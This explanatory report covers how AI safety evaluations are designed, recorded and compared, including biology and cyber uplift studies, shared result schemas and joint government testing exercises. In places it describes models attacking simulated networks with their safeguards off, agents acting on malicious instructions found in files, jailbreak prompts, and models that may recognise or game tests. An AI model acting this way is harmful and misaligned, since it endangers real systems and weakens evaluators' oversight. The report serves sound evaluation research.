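*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, but on computer-based tasks. The 57 participants answered biology questions or completed programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so many participants were not using them as effectively as they could have.

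The study randomly assigned 47 of its 57 participants to do their task either with AI or without it. The other ten, who had no scientific background, alternated between the two. Alternating has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but a predictable order protects less well against bias than a random one.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study that tested whether AI helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned with AI from the start, another without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons.

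This design measures AI's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one. But no group revised its plan without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day may be due to the extra time.

Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier study by RAND, a research organisation, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

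In cybersecurity, *Beyond Automation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 40 people tried to break into a test network. The researchers paired participants with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. The same AI setup could not get into any internal computer on its own, so the study could measure a human contribution that a test of the model alone would miss.

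| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Comparison group | Confirmed registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completion of three laboratory tasks | Internet without AI | Yes, AsPredicted |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on eight sets of biology tasks | Internet without AI | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Three groups of non-experts | Experts' scores for attack plans | Internet without AI | No |
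| RAND | 15 teams | Viability of attack plans | Internet without AI | No |
| *Beyond Automation* | 40 people in matched pairs | Security flaws found, with severity ratings | No language models | No |

The other teams may also have lodged plans, but only Hong and colleagues' registration is confirmed.

No two of these studies could sensibly be pooled as they stand. Hong's and Zhang's trials both gave novices some of the same models and compared those novices with people using the internet, but one trial measured success at physical work and the other measured correct answers. Putting their two ratios into the standard formula gives a pooled ratio of about 3.3, which describes neither kind of task. About 84% of the variation between the two results would be heterogeneity rather than chance.

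RAND's and Amazon's studies are closer in subject, since both judged attack plans. An analyst could convert the scores for biological plans to a common scale, as researchers did for the antidepressant trials, and average them. But one study tested teams and the other tested individuals. The average would also combine models from different generations, so it wouldn't measure how dangerous either generation was.

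Even the word "novice" has no agreed meaning. Amazon required its biology participants to have passed at least one college course in a relevant subject. Hong and colleagues allowed up to two weeks of experience with the main laboratory techniques, while Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. Some of Zhang's participants had experience testing language models, which could have made them unusually good at using AI.

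Results may also differ between occupations. Paskov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues as an example where access to AI did not improve the performance of experienced software developers. An average across software, laboratory work and attack planning would hide the differences that matter most for safety.

Unpublished studies are another obstacle. Of the 16 studies covered in Paskov's interviews, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. The true share of unpublished studies is probably higher, because the team started from published work when looking for interviewees and only one person from an AI company agreed to take part. A registry could at least list the unpublished studies while keeping dangerous details sealed.

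Paskov's interviewees proposed shared task libraries and standard control groups, which would play the same role in uplift studies as core outcome sets do in trials of one disease. They also wanted companies to keep model versions fixed during a study.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on common guidance for these studies. On 24 November 2026 it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The notice asks for comments on an initial draft (SP 2400-801) by 22 February 2027. To make studies easier to pool, the guidance would need to cover who counts as a novice, what the control arm may use, and which results every study should report. Registering studies in advance would guard against later changes to those choices.

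### Linking studies of successive models

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then all three companies had newer models, and the paper cites documents on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex. Rerunning the trial on a new model would require recruiting another 150 people, which an automated test doesn't require.

Some results become outdated faster than others. If a model from 2025 clearly helped novices, a more capable one with similar safeguards will probably help at least as much, but a finding of no difference may no longer hold once a better model comes out. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

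Repeating the control arm makes it easier to compare studies from different years. Suppose researchers repeat the cell-growing task in 2027 with a new model, and 85% of people succeed with AI and 63% without it. Success with AI has risen 16 points, from 69% to 85%. But success without AI has also risen, from 55% to 63%, perhaps because there are better videos online. The benefit of AI has therefore grown by only about 8 points, from about 14 to 22.

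This comparison works only if both trials use the same task, pass mark and kind of participant. Even then, with arms the same size as Hong's, the margin of error on the 8-point increase would be about 20 points either way.

A repeated control arm also can't correct for people getting better at using AI. Their improvement would raise success only in the AI arm and be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Researchers could avoid this by giving the 2025 model to a third arm of the 2027 trial. They could then compare the old and new models directly, among people with the same experience of AI. The margin of error would fall to about 12 points, or about 7 if three such trials were pooled.

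The third arm requires access to the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn. Developers could preserve a copy for researchers, or researchers could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. An open-weight model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, but it only has to be a fixed point of comparison.

A control arm without AI becomes less realistic as companies build AI into search engines and everyday software. Keeping one would still show the full increase in what people can do with AI, even when few people work without it. If researchers instead gave the control arm last year's model, each study would measure only the improvement since that model. If each new model adds 10 points to what people could do with the last one, five successive studies would each find a 10-point improvement, although the total increase is 50 points. One of Paskov's interviewees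 called this a "boiling frog" problem.

A fixed set of tasks also becomes less useful over time. Some of Zhang's participants found questions from two of the tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. Developers might also train their models on published tasks. Researchers could keep the tasks private and replace a few at a time, so that each study still shares most of its tasks with the one before.

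The tasks also need to be the right difficulty. If almost everyone fails, as in Hong's trial, or almost everyone succeeds, even a large benefit may not show up in the main result. Recording the same intermediate steps in every study would help, because people who never finish a task may still get further with AI than without it.

Several laboratories could also run the same trial at once, agreeing on the tasks, models and main measure before starting, as the teams testing steroids for COVID-19 agreed on how to count deaths. Five laboratories working in parallel could gather the data for Hong's question in eight weeks. If the five trials ran one after another, each would test a different generation of models.

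## What should a shared record of an evaluation result contain?

To combine results from several evaluators, an analyst needs to know what each score measures and how the evaluator got it. A result schema is an agreed, machine-readable list of fields for this information, like the CDISC formats for clinical trial data. In 2026, two linked projects published schemas for AI evaluations. Both work best for tests in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. Safety tests need more fields, such as whether the model's safeguards were on.

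### One record, block by block

*Every Eval Ever* stores each evaluation run in one file with five blocks of fields. About 40 researchers gave structured comments on the design, and about 110 commented informally.

The first block describes the source of the result. It records who ran the test and whether the score came directly from the test's output or from a paper or leaderboard. It also records whether the evaluator developed the model, since a developer has more reason to want a good score.

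The second block identifies the model and how the evaluator accessed it. Some evaluators send questions to a company's servers, while others run the model on their own computers. The block has a separate field for each route because the platform can affect the answers.

The third block holds the settings, such as the temperature, the number of samples and the text that makes the model stop writing. If nobody knows a setting, the record lists it as missing. Filling in the harness's default value would be riskier, because readers couldn't tell whether the evaluation had actually used it.

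The fourth block contains the results and an explanation of what the measure means. It includes whether a higher or lower score is better, the range of possible scores, and whether the score is a continuous number, a yes-or-no result or a grade such as low, medium or high. A score of 0.31 would be good on a test of how often a model produces abusive text, but poor on a programming test. The block also has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals.

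The optional fifth block links to a second file of item-level data, which gives the model's answer and score on each task. The file can hold single answers, whole conversations or, for agents, a log of every tool the model used. Romero, Orallo and colleagues (2026), in *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, call detailed item-level data exactly what the field needs. They think the main challenge is organising expensive agent tests so that others can reuse the results.

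Typing all this in by hand would deter most evaluators, so the project supplies converters, programs that read the logs of three common harnesses (HELM, lm-eval-harness and *Inspect*) and copy the information into the right fields. For the Capture the Flag exercise, the *Inspect* log already contains the model's name, its messages and its score, so the evaluator wouldn't need to enter them. If the log includes results for each task, the converter also creates the item-level file.

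Other software then checks that the required fields are present and contain the right type of entry. It can reject a temperature of "medium", but it can't verify that the evaluator used the recorded temperature of 0.7.

### Incomplete and conflicting records

*Every Eval Ever* requires few fields, so contributors can leave out most of what they don't know. A stricter format would have excluded most existing results, since almost all of them lack at least one basic setting. But a result can enter the database without the details an analyst needs to pool it.

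The project also keeps results that contradict each other, and counts both of LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores as valid records. Each run gets its own random identifier, which is safer than one based on the settings because two runs with the same recorded settings may differ in something nobody wrote down. Contributors can't edit a record after the project accepts it, but they can add a correction or retract it, so its history stays visible.

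The project is right to keep conflicting records for meta-analysis, because choosing one "true" score for each model would hide the differences between results that analysts need to explain. But keeping every record also makes it easier to count the same result twice. Suppose an evaluator submits a score of 60% on 100 tasks, and somebody else copies that score from a leaderboard. An analyst who treats these as two tests would calculate a standard error of 3.5 points instead of the correct 4.9. The project's software warns about possible duplicates but can't catch them all.

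The format is still changing. EvalEval's *Review summary*, published by the coalition behind both projects, listed 79 open comments on one version of the schema in July 2026. One user complained that an average over a set of benchmarks looks just like a score on a single benchmark, so software can't reliably distinguish them. In a multilingual test, for example, a meta-analysis could include both the overall average and the scores for each language, counting the same answers twice.

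Another open question is how to describe the source when a website republishes someone else's score. According to EvalEval, a proposed fix would record the relationship between the developer and whoever ran the test, and list the website separately. Otherwise, a developer's own safety score could appear to be independent confirmation.

### Matching names before joining results

An analyst can't combine two results without knowing that they concern the same model and the same test. Reuel and colleagues found one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places. Benchmarks also go by several names. Evaluation Cards, the format they developed, therefore gives each result a five-level name. The table shows how this works for a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH".

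| Level | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own tasks and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The full name shows that the 99.4% covers only part of one benchmark in the family. Someone with a score for all of MATH-500 would know not to treat the two scores as repeats of the same test.

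Splits are especially useful in safety testing, where a single average can hide a serious weakness. For example, if a model is tested on ten equally sized categories of harmful requests and complies with 1% of requests in nine of them and 50% in the tenth, its average compliance rate is only 5.9%.

Reuel and colleagues use software to match the different names. The software can miss a match and leave results that belong together separate, or match too freely and merge results for different things. For example, the two saved versions of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack. Merging these results would give 9 of 20, or 45%, and hide any improvement between the versions.

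In the project's own check, the matching software was right for only about three quarters of the benchmarks. Evaluators could avoid much of this guesswork by recording a permanent identifier when they run the test, as medical journals do when they print a trial's registry number. Developers would have to give every snapshot its own identifier, including versions they never release.

### Standards for human readers

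Developers describe many of their most important safety tests in system cards, which are written for people to read. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for these documents that starts with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers can follow its three-page template and model examples, and outsiders can use them to judge whether a report gives enough detail.

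*STREAM (ChemBio)* treats how the results affected the developer's decisions as part of what the public needs to know. For example, if a model correctly answers 60% of questions about handling viruses, readers also need to know whether the developer considered that score dangerous and what it did as a result.

However, even a system card that follows the standard perfectly is a document, so an analyst would have to copy its figures into a database by hand. In a comparison of reporting tools, Reuel and colleagues credit STREAM with partial coverage of what evaluators should report, but not with a format for data from individual runs. Developers could use both by storing each result in a shared format and generating the system card's tables from it.

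Researchers have also tried to get the whole field to agree on good practice. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the Evals-Consensus project, a preregistered consultation of people from government, industry, academia and evaluation practice. The project used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers.

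Romero and colleagues report that, by June, Evals-Consensus had published guidance and a public statement with signatories around the world. The guidance covers how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. One of the Evaluation Cards researchers works for Evals-Consensus, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

Evaluators can agree on what to report and still produce results that can't be combined. Medical researchers had this problem with some core outcome sets, which named an outcome but not how to measure it. Two AI evaluators could both follow advice to disclose their elicitation effort, with one writing "extensive" and the other "300 staff hours". A schema would need to specify the unit for reporting effort.

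### A record of the Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results, announced in December 2026, show how much a safety result depends on the test conditions. The table is a sample record for GPT-6.2 Astra, based on the institute's announcement and on two news articles about its technical report, by Constantin and by Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

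| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | UK AI Security Institute, a government body |
| Model | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release version |
| Test dates | 10 to 13 November 2026 |
| Test | Zero Energy, a simulated company network with corporate, management and research sections |
| Goal | Recover the research section's administrator password in scrambled form |
| Intended starting access | A computer connected to the network, without a company login |
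| Extra starting access | A router error let the model reach protected internal systems directly |
| Model's cyber safeguards | Off |
| Automatic defences | Security software on each computer, but some Windows protections off |
| Defenders | None, human or AI |
| Human help for the model | None |
| Runs | 12 started, 12 completed, 12 successful |
| Median run | 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens, $168 |
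| Use in decisions | The institute says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating |

A leaderboard would reduce all this to "Zero Energy: 100%". Readers might then conclude that anyone with a subscription could use the model to break into a well-defended company, even though the public version has its safeguards on and a real company might have staff who notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

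The router error also makes the result harder to interpret. The institute meant the model to break into the network's outward-facing computers first, but Zorz explains that the error let the model skip that step by disguising its connections as coming from inside the network. Nobody can tell from these runs whether the model would have succeeded without the error.

If the institute fixes the router, the record will need a version number for the range. Otherwise, a later model that fails on the repaired network might look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, when in fact it faced a harder test.

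The term "cyber range" covers different conditions. AISI has noted that its ranges lacked both active defenders and defensive tools, while Zero Energy had the tools but no defenders. If the record had separate fields for defenders and tools, an analyst could select only the tests with similar defences.

The record also needs separate fields for the number of runs started and the number completed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth. The success rate was 100% across the completed runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 100%. If the stopped run counts as a failure, the rate is 92% and the interval starts at 62%.

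A shared record should give the number of runs started and the reason for each exclusion, so that readers can consider whether the exclusions biased the result. Even exclusions that seem reasonable, such as leaving out a run stopped by a fault the model didn't cause, can introduce bias. Long runs are more exposed to such faults, and if they are also more likely to end in failure, leaving out the stopped runs will make the model look better than it is.

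The record should also list the number of tasks separately from the number of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes were all on the same network, Zero Energy, so they are good evidence of its chances of breaking into that network but provide very little evidence about others. If the record gave only a sample size of 12, an analyst might assume that the model had broken into 12 different networks.

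The record should include the cost of each run, so that readers can tell how a spending limit would have changed the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, but at least half of its runs cost $168 or more, so with a $100 limit per run it would have succeeded at most half the time. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429, so an evaluator with a $200 limit could have reported a large difference between the two models, even though both succeeded in every completed run.

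### Fields that safety tests need

*Every Eval Ever* can record an agent's tools and the isolated environment it worked in, but none of its five blocks is designed for the conditions of a safety test. A contributor could write "safeguards off" in a field for additional details, but evaluators would word such notes differently, making them hard for software to find and compare. A safety version of the schema could add the following fields.

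| Field | What the evaluator would enter |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | On, off or partly off, and which ones |
| Elicitation effort | Staff hours, computing budget and number of prompts tried |
| Opposition | Automatic defences, human defenders, both or neither |
| Starting access | What the evaluator intended and what the model actually had |
| Run count | Runs started, completed and excluded, with reasons |
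| Cheating | How the evaluator checked, and how many successes it rejected |
| Awareness | Signs that the model recognised the test |
| Training exposure | Whether the developer trained the model on this test or similar ones |
| Plan | Registration number and changes to the plan |
| Decision | The threshold, who set it and what happened as a result |
| Terms | Who paid, what access the evaluator had and who could block publication |

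Some of these ideas already appear in reporting guidance. The framework by Reuel and colleagues includes gaming and awareness, for example, but they turned only part of it into fields. They chose items that evaluators were likely to have published and left decisions made before a test, such as pilot runs, to preregistration systems. That made the format easier to fill in from existing documents, but a safety record would need at least a link to the preregistered plan.

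*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators also report their identity, their access to resources, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed the work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly asks outside evaluators who work within AI companies to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and it rules out payment that depends on the findings. These details help readers judge how independent a result is, because the label "third party" doesn't show whether the developer could have stopped publication.

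Only the developer can fill in some fields. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. An outside evaluator can't judge this without information about the training. Cotra also notes that companies don't usually make structured, standardized safety claims that others could check. The decision field would at least show which claim a result supports, though it couldn't make a vague claim precise.

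There is a good case for adding these fields under the existing rules of *Every Eval Ever*. A new field must already appear in at least one published result or evaluation framework, and most contributors must consider it necessary and expect other evaluators to be able to report it. Zero Energy meets the first condition for several of the fields, including safeguards, defenders and starting access. It may be harder to convince most contributors that the fields are necessary, because people who mostly study mathematics or programming benchmarks have little use for a field about defenders.

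### What to publish and what to hold back

Some of this information could help attackers or spoil the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends sharing openly by default but giving three audiences different levels of detail.

The public should get enough information to understand the result. ISED wants evaluators to publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of any weakness so they can fix it.

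The sample record for Zero Energy could be fully public. A trusted body might also get the network design and complete transcripts, so it could look for cheating or rebuild the range. If a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software during such a test, the software's maker would also need to know.

ISED identifies three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: test items with dangerous content, successful attack methods, and test sets that could end up in training data. Questions and answers about making weapons would help someone trying to make one, and a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help other people do the same. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and checked the test, and perhaps publish harmless invented examples.

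Leakage into training data is a problem even when the questions are harmless. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and a model that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Some test makers add a distinctive string so that developers can detect and remove the questions, but this doesn't reliably keep them out of training data.

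A private set of questions can reveal leakage. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits 200 questions in half, publishes one half and keeps the other secret. If a later model gets 90% on the public half and 70% on the private half, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and the model has probably seen the public questions. ISED advises withholding a large proportion of questions, because developers can also use published ones to generate similar questions for training. Experts still disagree about how much is enough.

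Keeping tasks secret conflicts with publishing item-level data, which helped researchers discover why some reruns of HELM benchmarks gave different scores. A partial solution is to publish a permanent code and a score for each task but not its text. Two evaluators who had used the same secret tasks could then compare their results task by task. Outsiders still couldn't check whether the scoring was fair, so a trusted body would need to inspect a sample of the answers.

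For any missing information, a shared record also has to show whether someone is withholding it or nobody has it. EvalEval is still discussing whether contributors should use "unknown" as the standard entry for every missing value. Safety records would need a separate "withheld" entry, with a reason and the name of the body that holds the information. An analyst could then ask for access instead of assuming that the evaluator never recorded it.

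### Optional or compulsory fields

Evaluators tend to leave fields empty when most are optional, as the public results in Evaluation Cards show. Medical registries have had the same problem. For example, sponsors of knee replacement trials often left deaths out of ClinicalTrials.gov until the table for them became compulsory.

Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists create extra work and have not been widely adopted. They therefore designed their format so that an evaluator who fills in only a few fields still produces a usable record. Compulsory fields could also make selective reporting worse. A developer with an embarrassing result might use a form it couldn't complete as an excuse to submit nothing, whereas an incomplete record would at least show that the result exists.

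Required fields don't guarantee useful entries. When companies rushed to register drug trials in 2005, many gave vague descriptions of the primary outcome. In AI evaluation, a reviewer quoted by EvalEval noticed that people who hadn't used a standard harness entered many different things in the field for the harness's name. Fixed choices help with simple facts, such as whether safeguards were on, but ISED warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage gaming or limit innovation.

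The objection to compulsory fields is strongest for old results. Nobody can recover the temperature of a 2023 test if the evaluator didn't save it, so requiring that field would only remove the result from the database. For new tests, the harness can record most settings automatically, and the extra work is mainly filling in the safety fields. The proposed list has only 11 of these, although some, such as elicitation effort, could take time to work out.

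A compromise for new results is to require an entry in every field but accept "unknown" and "withheld" as entries. Evaluators could then submit a result without every detail, but would have to acknowledge each gap. Analysts could set stricter conditions for their own work, for instance by pooling only results with a standard error and a known safeguard setting. It would be easy to spot an evaluator who kept entering "unknown" for settings that its own harness records.

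## Should every evaluator run the same protocol, and what have joint tests shown?

A shared record of how two evaluations differed doesn't remove the differences. Having every evaluator run the same protocol would make their scores comparable, but the protocol might understate the abilities of a model that needs different prompts or tools, as the CORE-Agent scaffold did with Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators who are free to look for the best setup will find more of what each model can do, but a higher score may then mean only that one team worked harder. Three joint exercises run by government institutes since 2024 give some idea of how much these choices matter.

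### Same scoring, different prompts

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) finished in July 2026, says evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria and the same graders. They can vary how they get the answers from the model, depending on the purpose of the test.

A company that wants to know which of two models works better with the prompt in its existing product should give both models that prompt, with the same settings. A government that wants to know whether either model could help an attacker should adapt the prompt to each model, because a poorly suited prompt shows little about what a model could do. In both cases, the evaluator should judge both models' answers by the same standard.

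Adapting the prompt leaves fewer tasks for the final score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning the prompt on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. With 100 tasks, the final score might therefore depend on only 25, and a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 10 points, compared with 5 if all 100 were used. Evaluators with very large sets of tasks can keep a larger share for the final score.

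The guidance covers automatically graded tests, mostly of what models know and can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and uplift studies. It also refers evaluators to other documents for problems specific to testing agents, although many of its recommendations apply to agents too. Many of the most important safety tests therefore fall outside it, and the joint exercises suggest that those tests are harder to score identically.

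### Three institutes and one model

The network ran its first exercise in October and November 2024, under its earlier name. Teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Two of the tests were GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer it gave.

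| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but their first results differed by 6.5 points, and chance would explain a difference of only about one point. The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, the gap between Singapore and the US almost disappeared.

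The American team's score on SQuAD was 9.4 points higher than the British team's because the teams deliberately used different amounts of elicitation on the same model. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason first and spent extra time improving the prompt. Neither the British nor the American team had made a mistake, so debugging would not have closed the gap.

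A uniform protocol would have prevented both gaps, but only the first was an error. On SQuAD, it would have hidden that a better prompt raised the score by several points. The teams preferred to report a range of scores across different setups. They also discussed agreeing on methods beforehand, through preregistration and a common way to report negative results.

### Ten languages and two kinds of judge

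The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering ten languages including English. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the main tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model then rated whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked the ratings.

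Human scorers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) later cited the exercise in discussing how safety training can weaken in other languages.

The automatic judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Japan's team gave a detailed breakdown for 400 answers from each model.

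| Model | Unacceptable answers, by the automatic judge | Unacceptable answers, by people |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 41 (10%) | 81 (20%) |
| Model 2 | 11 (3%) | 30 (8%) |

An institute that relied on the automatic judge would have reported half as many harmful answers from Model 1 as an institute that relied on people. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. The disagreement might have been larger if the people scoring the answers had not seen the judge's verdicts.

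Human scorers also differed from one another. An English-speaking and a French-speaking annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French speaker thought the details were specific enough to help a wrongdoer. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer.

Using a prompt in another language or country can also change what it tests. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word meaning "copy". Another prompt asked for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether the model would violate copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, so supplying the text there would not be a violation.

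Another part of the exercise tested Mistral Large's hacking ability. The UK ran all of these tests, with a limit of 100 messages and ten attempts at each task. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on prompts at the start made the results quicker to review than in the first exercise. But because only the UK ran these tests, they don't show how much another institute's results would have differed.

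### Agents, tools and hidden settings

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. In the first half, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or reveal private information. Others were harmless requests, but the agent might come across malicious instructions in a file or send data to the wrong person.

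Averaged across languages, one model behaved safely on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%. These rates came from a single run of each task, so a difference of a few points between two languages could easily be chance. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the verdicts of two automatic judges differed from people's on about 23% and 28% of the tasks. In some of these cases, an agent started on a harmful task, then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some automatic judges counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished the task.

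The safety scores also partly measured competence. An agent that couldn't get its tools to work failed the safety test on some harmless tasks, but on harmful tasks the same problem could prevent damage. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but completed only part of it, because they couldn't use the translated tools. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

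Even with the same data, the teams could report different scores. The Farsi section of the report gives the first model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French section gives it as 60%. One team may have counted all 156 tasks while the other left out about eight that nobody could assess. A common scoring rule therefore has to specify how to treat such tasks.

The second half tested hacking ability. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 40 tasks from the Cybench test and 79 from the Intercode test. They began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time.

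Most of the changes made little difference. The prompts tested had no significant effect on success, nor did removing one of the agent's tools. With double the token limit, the agent solved almost no extra tasks. A more capable model might have used the extra tokens better, so the result doesn't show that token limits are unimportant in general.

Temperature had a clear effect on only one of the models, which is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the summary of findings. The models probably responded differently because of other settings that also control randomness. Model F's settings excluded the least likely words at each step, while Model E's did not. A protocol that fixed only the temperature would therefore have given the two models different amounts of randomness, even though their records showed the same temperature.

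The institutes studied token limits with a method that could also help analysts compare separate evaluations. They recorded how many tokens each successful attempt had used, then calculated how many attempts would have succeeded under a lower limit. If one evaluator allows 5 million tokens and another allows 1 million, an analyst with the first evaluator's logs can estimate the agent's score at 1 million. The estimate assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit, which may be wrong if the agent knows the limit.

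The exercise also exposed a danger of uniform protocols. The instructions for one Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. If a hundred evaluators ran the same faulty task, they would get similar low scores, and readers might take their agreement as proof that the scores were sound. Evaluators who had built their own tasks would probably not have made the same mistake.

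### Tests by two governments or two companies

The United States and the United Kingdom have also worked together outside the network. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* describes an agreement that included at least one joint test of a publicly available model. Their institutes later tested a model together before its release, according to a list of NIST announcements.

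In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In ExploitBench, the model gets 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and tries to turn them into working attacks. The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

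| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, another Chinese model | 24.4% | 11 |
| Leading US models, on average | 76.2% | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the precise ExploitBench scores. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the best models had completed it in six and seven. The institutes turned off the US models' system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

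These figures are useful for comparing models because two governments endorse the same method. But the institutes published a single set of results, so readers can't tell how closely the two teams would have agreed if they had worked separately. The scope was also narrow, because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed the institutes to run only some of their tests. They had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

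In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other, and both published their findings in August. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes. The ranking of the two companies' models on these tests depends on how the scorer weighs a refusal against a wrong answer.

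Testing each other's models gave both companies an outside check on their work. But each used its own tests, so the exchange didn't show whether they would get the same score from the same test. To find that out, each company would have to run both sets of tests on all the models.

### What a round robin measures

Round-robin comparisons are a standard way for measurement laboratories to find out how much their results depend on who does the measuring. An organiser sends portions of one sample to many laboratories, and each measures its portion without seeing the others' results.

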